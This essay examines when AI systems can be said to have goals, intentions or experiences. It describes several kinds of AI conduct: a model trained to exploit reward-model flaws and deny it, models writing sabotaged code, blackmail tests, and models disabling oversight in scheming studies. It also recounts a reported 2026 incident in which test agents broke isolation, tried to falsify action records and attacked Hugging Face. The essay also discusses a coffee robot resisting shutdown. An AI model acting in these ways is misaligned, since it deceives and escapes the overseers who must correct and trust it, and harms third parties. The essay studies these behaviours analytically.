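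The experiments don't show that Claude has experiences. In each one, the researchers changed some of the model's internal activity and observed a change in what it said or worked out. Someone who thinks experience involves more than having information available for such uses can accept all of these results. Dehaene and Naccache think it involves nothing more, so for them the results bear directly on whether a machine could be conscious. But that conclusion depends on their theory, which the experiments don't establish. Even Dehaene and Naccache advise caution, because the model has no body and no lasting memory of its own past, and its activity doesn't keep circulating as activity in the brain does. Gurnee and colleagues take no position, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a commentary from outside Anthropic, says that the work shows neither that Claude has experiences nor that it lacks them.

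Asking the model doesn't help much either. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude's descriptions of what it is like to be Claude became flatter and more mechanical, but so did its descriptions of someone else's feelings in an imaginary scene. The J-space seems to help Claude produce language about experience in general.

### Unable to say, trained to deny, or lying

A model might deny having a goal that it does have for several reasons. It may be unable to report the goal, as the model that chose hotels for Prometheus was at first unable to report the preferences it was acting on. Its developers may have trained it to say "I have no goals of my own", so that it would say this whether or not it was true. Or it may be deceiving the person who asked, but only if it represents the goal and denies it in order to mislead.

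In a 2025 paper on hidden objectives, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model that helps separate these cases. Developers often train language models with a reward model, an automatic grader that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model to exploit flaws in such graders, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong because the grader supposedly gave such recipes higher scores. They also trained it not to admit this. When people asked the assistant about its objective, it denied having one of this kind. But a language model can also write the *user's* side of a conversation, and when this one did, it revealed the objective.

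So the model could put its objective into words, but it denied having that objective when it played the assistant, the role in which the researchers had trained it to do so. It is less clear whether this was deception, since a model might repeat a rewarded denial without aiming to mislead anyone. It would look more like deception if the model admitted the objective whenever doing so had no bad consequences for it, denied the objective when the truth would lead someone to retrain the model, and tried a different story when the first one failed.

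The J-space offers another way to check whether models can report their goals. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model trained to appease the biases of reward models, and found "reward" and "bias" among the words it was ready to output. In another model, which had learned to write subtly sabotaged code, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" were active as it began replying to ordinary coding requests, even when the replies looked harmless. This is some evidence that these models could have reported something about what they were doing.

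However, a list of active words is little evidence of how the model is combining them. "Fraud" might be part of a plan to commit fraud, a description of what the model expects to write, or a warning against fraud. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their tool misses this structure. A list with no suspicious words also wouldn't prove that a model is harmless. If training had reinforced a habit of sabotage enough, the model might carry it out without using the J-space, as it does when breaking lines.

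A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed the executive, but internal patterns associated with "fake" and "fictional" were active while it read the emails. When the researchers suppressed patterns like these, it sometimes threatened blackmail. A model's answers about its goals might depend on the same suspicion, so it may not give the same reassuring answer outside a test.

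Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, tried to detect denials that a model itself represents as false. They trained a classifier to predict the true answer to a yes-or-no question from a model's internal activity, even when the model was about to give the opposite answer. Their main example was Qwen3-32B. When it denied knowing about things like fraud, which it almost certainly did know about, the classifier indicated that the true answer was yes. The model also denied being conscious, and the classifier's answer to that question was also no. On average, it gave a probability of 0.07 to the claim that the model was sentient, compared with 0.98 for the same claim about humans. Two other classifiers failed to catch the denials about fraud, so the result depends a good deal on which method one trusts.

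Researchers could use the same approach on a model that denies having a goal, provided they first tested it on models whose goals they already knew. If the classifier labelled the denial false, that would suggest the model was saying something it represented as false. But training might change what a model represents as true along with what it says. And a model that was mistaken about its goal would pass the test, just as Marta would pass a lie detector when she says she walks past Ines's house for the exercise.

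## When is it justified to say that an AI system has a goal?

A language model's account of what it is trying to do may come from how it learned to talk about itself, not from whatever guides its behaviour. We face a similar problem with animals, which can't say what they want. We conclude that a cat wants to go out because it scratches at the door and stops when someone opens it. The claim that an AI system has a goal could similarly rest on how well the goal predicts what the system does, or on what the system would have done if the outcome had been certain anyway. It could also rest on finding something inside the system that represents the outcome and drives it to act.

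### Predicting what a system will do

In his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, Daniel Dennett argues that a system really has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does, over a wide range of situations, by assuming that it has them. On his view, we don't need to find anything further inside it. Suppose a woman is playing chess against a computer. She could in principle work out its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but she will do much better by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then asking what it ought to do. Dennett calls this adopting the intentional stance.

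This may seem to make goals too easy to have, since one could say that a lectern stays where it is because it wants to be there. Dennett replied that attributing a desire to the lectern doesn't help us predict what it will do, whereas we could hardly predict the chess computer's moves without assuming that it is trying to win. He thought that even a thermostat has something like beliefs and desires, and that it differs from a person only in degree.

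A more serious difficulty is that two different goals can lead us to the same predictions. Researchers trained an AI system to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin at the right-hand end of each level. In the levels it trained on, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the end" predicted its behaviour equally well. But when the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the system ignored it and ran to the end.

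### What if it had happened anyway?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use this case in *The Reasons that Agents Act* to illustrate a test for what an agent intends. An agent acted to bring about an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent had that outcome been certain to happen whatever the agent did.

For example, a robot can deliver a parcel or stay put. For the robot, the parcel's arrival has a value of 10 and the journey has a value of −3. The noise made by the journey has a value of 0, as does staying put.

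| Situation | Value of delivering | Value of staying put | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 | Delivers |
| The parcel will arrive anyway | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 | Stays put |
| There will be a noise anyway | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 | Delivers |

The robot intended the delivery, because it would have no reason to go if the parcel were going to arrive anyway. It didn't intend the noise, because it would still go if the noise were going to happen anyway.

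In general, let *π* be what the agent does, *π′* something else it could have done, and *Y* a set of outcomes. The agent intends *Y* if, for some *π′*,

*expected value of π ≤ expected value of π′ with Y fixed as π would have made it*

For the parcel, the inequality is 7 ≤ 10, which is true. For the noise, it is 7 ≤ 0, which is false. If we fixed the parcel and the noise together, we would get 7 ≤ 10 again, and the noise would seem to be intended. Ward and colleagues therefore require *Y* to be the smallest set that passes. They need sets because people often act for several reasons at once. Someone might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, when none of these reasons alone would have been enough. She intends all three, but not the newsletter that the charity starts sending her.

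The definition also covers means. A robot that has to stay switched on to fetch coffee will resist being switched off. It wouldn't need to resist if nobody could switch it off, so under the definition it intends to stay on. A system doesn't intend outcomes it can't affect. A video app that gains whenever someone keeps watching also gains if she falls asleep with it running, but it didn't intend her to fall asleep if it couldn't have caused that.

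An outside observer usually doesn't know how much a system values an outcome. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version of their definition that needs only behaviour. The observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always does what is best for it and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. When they told it to get a user to say "banana", it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but not if the user had said "apple".

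In another of their tests, GPT-4 translated a French text that gave instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or made avoiding harm count for more than being helpful. The test works only if making the outcome certain leaves the system's other beliefs and goals unchanged. That is hard to do with a language model, because the only way to tell it that an outcome is certain is to change the text it responds to.

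A system can also pass the test without having an intention in Bratman's sense. His video-game player shoots at two linked targets, knowing that he can hit only one. He would have no reason to play if the hit he scored had been certain anyway, so he passes for whichever target he hits, although Bratman argues that he intended to hit neither. A thermostat passes too, because it leaves the heating off if the room will be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very wide range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent. Passing the test is good evidence of what a system's behaviour is for, but it doesn't show that the system has settled on anything.

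### Looking for the goal inside

In the 1970s, David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes and wants. Nobody can do this with a real person, because we don't know enough about anyone's brain. But researchers can record everything that happens inside an artificial neural network and test what it would do in other conditions. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that they try to solve Lewis's problem for AI systems. His aim is a "thought log", a running list of what a system believes, wants and intends. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then the judgement that a certain queen move would probably win, and then the goal of making that move.

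Such a log would have to contain more than concepts, because "fraud" can be active in a model's J-space whether the model is planning fraud or warning against it. Complete thoughts wouldn't be enough either, because a system that represents a war breaking out might want a war, expect one, or be supposing one for the sake of argument.

The methods Chalmers reviewed in January 2025 were better at finding beliefs than goals. In one study, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered the activity so that a black piece on one square registered as white, the network chose moves that suited a white piece there. This is good evidence that the network represents the board. But the researchers could train the probe only because they knew where the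 pieces were. To train a probe for goals in the same way, they would need systems whose goals they already knew.

There may be a deeper reason why goals are harder to find. Chalmers describes two ways in which an internal state can come to represent something. It can carry information about the thing, as a brain cell does if it fires when there is an edge in view, or it can be used to produce behaviour directed at the thing. Beliefs should usually carry information about how things are, but a goal often concerns something that hasn't happened and may never. So to identify a goal from a system's internal states, researchers have to find out what the suspected state makes the system do, perhaps by strengthening or suppressing it. They are still studying counterfactual behaviour, but they can change the suspected goal directly, without having to persuade the system that an outcome is certain.

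A goal may also be inactive when researchers look for it. People keep their intentions while they are asleep, and Chalmers suggests that the equivalent in a neural network would be stored in its weights, the fixed numbers that training produces, rather than in its activity at a given moment. A goal that the system will pursue later could therefore be absent from a log of its current activity.

### Too many explanations fit

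Suppose a delivery robot leaves a parcel at number 14 when the label says 12. It may have been trying to deliver to number 12 and mistaken the house, or it may have been trying to deliver to number 14. Its behaviour fits either combination of belief and goal. We could point out the house number and see whether it moves the parcel, but if it doesn't, it may still be trying to deliver to number 12 and not believe us.

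In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that this problem affects attempts to build a lie detector for AI systems. To test a detector, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive. Deceiving someone means trying to give them a false belief, so to label an example, researchers must know what the system believes and what it is trying to do. Smith and colleagues think that finding this out is difficult at best for current language models, and that there may sometimes be no definite answer.

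One of their examples is a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to hide the bias, or it may only have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden raises the same question. If it stops once its owner is clearly sceptical, it may be responding to what she thinks, but if it carries on, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

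Smith and colleagues recommend running many variations of this kind on language models, but warn that a new prompt can change what a model believes, as seems to have happened with the explosive. Even so, attributing a goal needn't be arbitrary. Each variation rules out some combinations of belief and goal, and an explanation that needs a new mistaken belief for every new result becomes less plausible with each one. The same is true of people, but we already know roughly what humans tend to want, so we don't seriously consider that Marta might be walking past the house to count its bricks. We know much less about what a language model might want.

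The problem also arises in training. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts as feedback. Even if the engineer is always right during training, the system might learn either to say whether the code is correct or to say what the engineer would say. The difference appears only when the system is given code with a mistake too subtle for the engineer to notice.

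They prove that feedback of this kind can't guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. The result depends on two conditions that their abstract leaves out. The evaluator must be liable to make mistakes outside the training examples, and the training method must not tend to favour one fully capable system over another. Real training methods may well favour some systems, perhaps those with simpler solutions. They also prove only that training *may* produce a system that copies its evaluator, not that this is likely.

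The theorem concerns honesty about the world, but a similar worry applies to asking a model for its goals. Developers can't check the answers directly, so they may reward whatever sounds right to them. The theorem doesn't rule out discovering later whether an answer was true or only sounded right, by testing the system in new situations or looking inside it. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide better feedback.

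Researchers can also see goals because they hope or fear that a system has them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to talk. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and many people took this for a new phrase. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. When he studied the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In his longest "sentence", of 16 signs, Nim kept asking for an orange, with the signs in no particular order. He seemed to have learned that signing a lot brought treats.

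Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the scheming studies, including reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions and no clear account of what would count as scheming. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. Some of the models then disabled a system for overseeing them. This shows that they could do it, but it is weak evidence of whether they would do it without such an instruction. Summerfield and colleagues still think the risk of scheming is serious enough to deserve better evidence. Some much less artificial evidence appeared a year after they wrote.

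### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to obtain a hidden code from a program by using one particular security flaw. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings from six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

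They conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. The best evidence is that the agents already had the answers. Many of the tasks were impossible to do in the permitted way, but within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task. This was in effect an accidental version of Ward's test, because the agents carried on even though their access to the codes was guaranteed. Getting the codes therefore can't have been enough to explain the attack.

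The agents' next step makes sense only in light of what they believed. They thought the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any code they had obtained in the wrong way, and they hoped that data on Hugging Face would show them how it decided. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such scorer, and an agent could have got full marks just by handing in the code. An observer who knew this but not what the agents believed would have found the attack baffling.

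The agents' messages and private reasoning also support attributing this motive to them. Written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model, but these agents seem to have made little effort to disguise their reasoning. Many looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering what they had written in private. They also tried several other ways to get around the scorer they imagined, as we would expect if they had a fixed goal and could choose how to pursue it.

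The end of the attack is harder to interpret. Activity fell when the agents had found nothing useful about the scorer, which fits the motive, but a large share of them had also stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside had shut them down. One agent is a clearer case, because it hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the test and seemed to lose interest after others reported no connection.

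Even if Wijk and colleagues are right about why the attack began, many of the agents that joined it may have had other reasons. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to raise their own scores. In their reasoning, they often mentioned helping their peers. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught them to cooperate with other agents in some situations, so some of them may have been following requests.

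The report also relies heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search about 1,300 very long transcripts. Wijk and colleagues warn that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Washoe's and Nim's trainers had the same weakness, and Sol had another because about 5 per cent of the agents were copies of it. But the investigators believe they had a bit over 90 per cent of the relevant activity, so they weren't relying on a few memorable stories.

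Investigators could test the proposed motive by running the agents again and convincing them that the scorer checks only the code. If the motive is right, the agents should hand in the code and leave Hugging Face alone. But the investigators had no access to the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had none either. The Decoder reports that METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in such incidents. Without that experiment, the motive is well supported but not established, although the evidence for it is better than the evidence for most of the hidden motives that psychoanalysts have attributed to their patients.

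### Goals without intentions?

The agents stated their aim, argued about it and made plans around it, so nothing in this case resembles an unconscious intention like Marta's. If they lacked intentions, it wasn't because the aim was cut off from their reasoning.

One agent's behaviour seems to fit the role that Bratman gives to intentions. It promised to carry out an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then later tried to postpone the experiment for two hours. After another agent told it to honour its commitment, it reconsidered and appears to have gone ahead. If having an intention means having a state that plays this role, the agent seems to have had one. The parcel robot has a goal but makes no plans, so on this account it has no intentions, whatever Ward's definition implies.

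If intention requires consciousness, the agents had intentions only if they were conscious, which their behaviour doesn't settle. On Searle's connection principle, a system that could never be conscious has no real intentions. Bayne's argument would have an odder result, because it covers volitions but not standing intentions. An agent without experience might then, at most, intend for days to pass a test without willing any of the actions it took to pass it. But the agents' behaviour is some reason to doubt that coordination requires consciousness in every kind of mind. They combined information, plans and promises over several days, and nobody has shown that they needed experience to do so.

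Chalmers suggests that engineers can avoid this dispute by using a broader notion of goals that doesn't require a mind, so that even a thermostat can have the goal of reaching 70 degrees. He thinks that words such as "belief" and "desire" have several meanings, and that arguments over which systems really have beliefs and desires are partly about what the words mean. This approach seems right for predicting what a system will do, but it is less satisfactory when more than prediction depends on the word, as in the Model Penal Code, where acting purposely requires a "conscious object".

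### Could a goal matter without experience?

In their 2024 report "Taking AI Welfare Seriously", Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, including Chalmers, argue that some AI systems may soon have moral status, meaning that their interests would count for their own sake. The systems could have this status because they are conscious or, even without consciousness, because they are what the report calls robust agents. Such an agent would pursue goals using states that work like beliefs, desires and intentions, and might also reflect on whether its goals were worth having. Long and Sebo think it is uncertain whether this kind of agency is enough for moral status, and that the uncertainty is a reason for AI companies to start preparing.

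The case for agency begins with harms that people don't feel. If someone secretly destroys a novelist's only manuscript and she dies without finding out, he seems to have harmed her. So perhaps it can be bad for someone to have their goals frustrated, even if they never experience the frustration. But the novelist was conscious, and the book mattered to her while she was writing it, so the example doesn't show that a goal can matter if it belongs to something that has never experienced anything.

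Having goals in Chalmers's broad sense is clearly not enough to make a system matter morally, because opening a window doesn't wrong a thermostat. A defender of the agency view can reply that a thermostat has no plans and can't ask itself whether 70 degrees is worth aiming at. But it is hard to see why planning and reflection would make the frustration of a system's goals matter if there is nothing it is like to be that system. Anyone who thinks they would needs to explain what they contribute besides making the system seem more like us.

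In August 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, called work on AI welfare premature and dangerous, partly because it could encourage people to believe that chatbots are conscious. He may be right about the danger, but that doesn't settle whether an agent without consciousness could have interests.

If such an agent could, we would need to know which of its goals it had for their own sake. The agent that promised to risk its task wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the time it had left, which could be a wish to go on existing. Following Ward's test, we can ask whether the agent would still have tried to keep running if it had been sure of passing. If not, it wanted the time only as a means to a good score, and shutting it down once it had passed would not have frustrated any of its goals.
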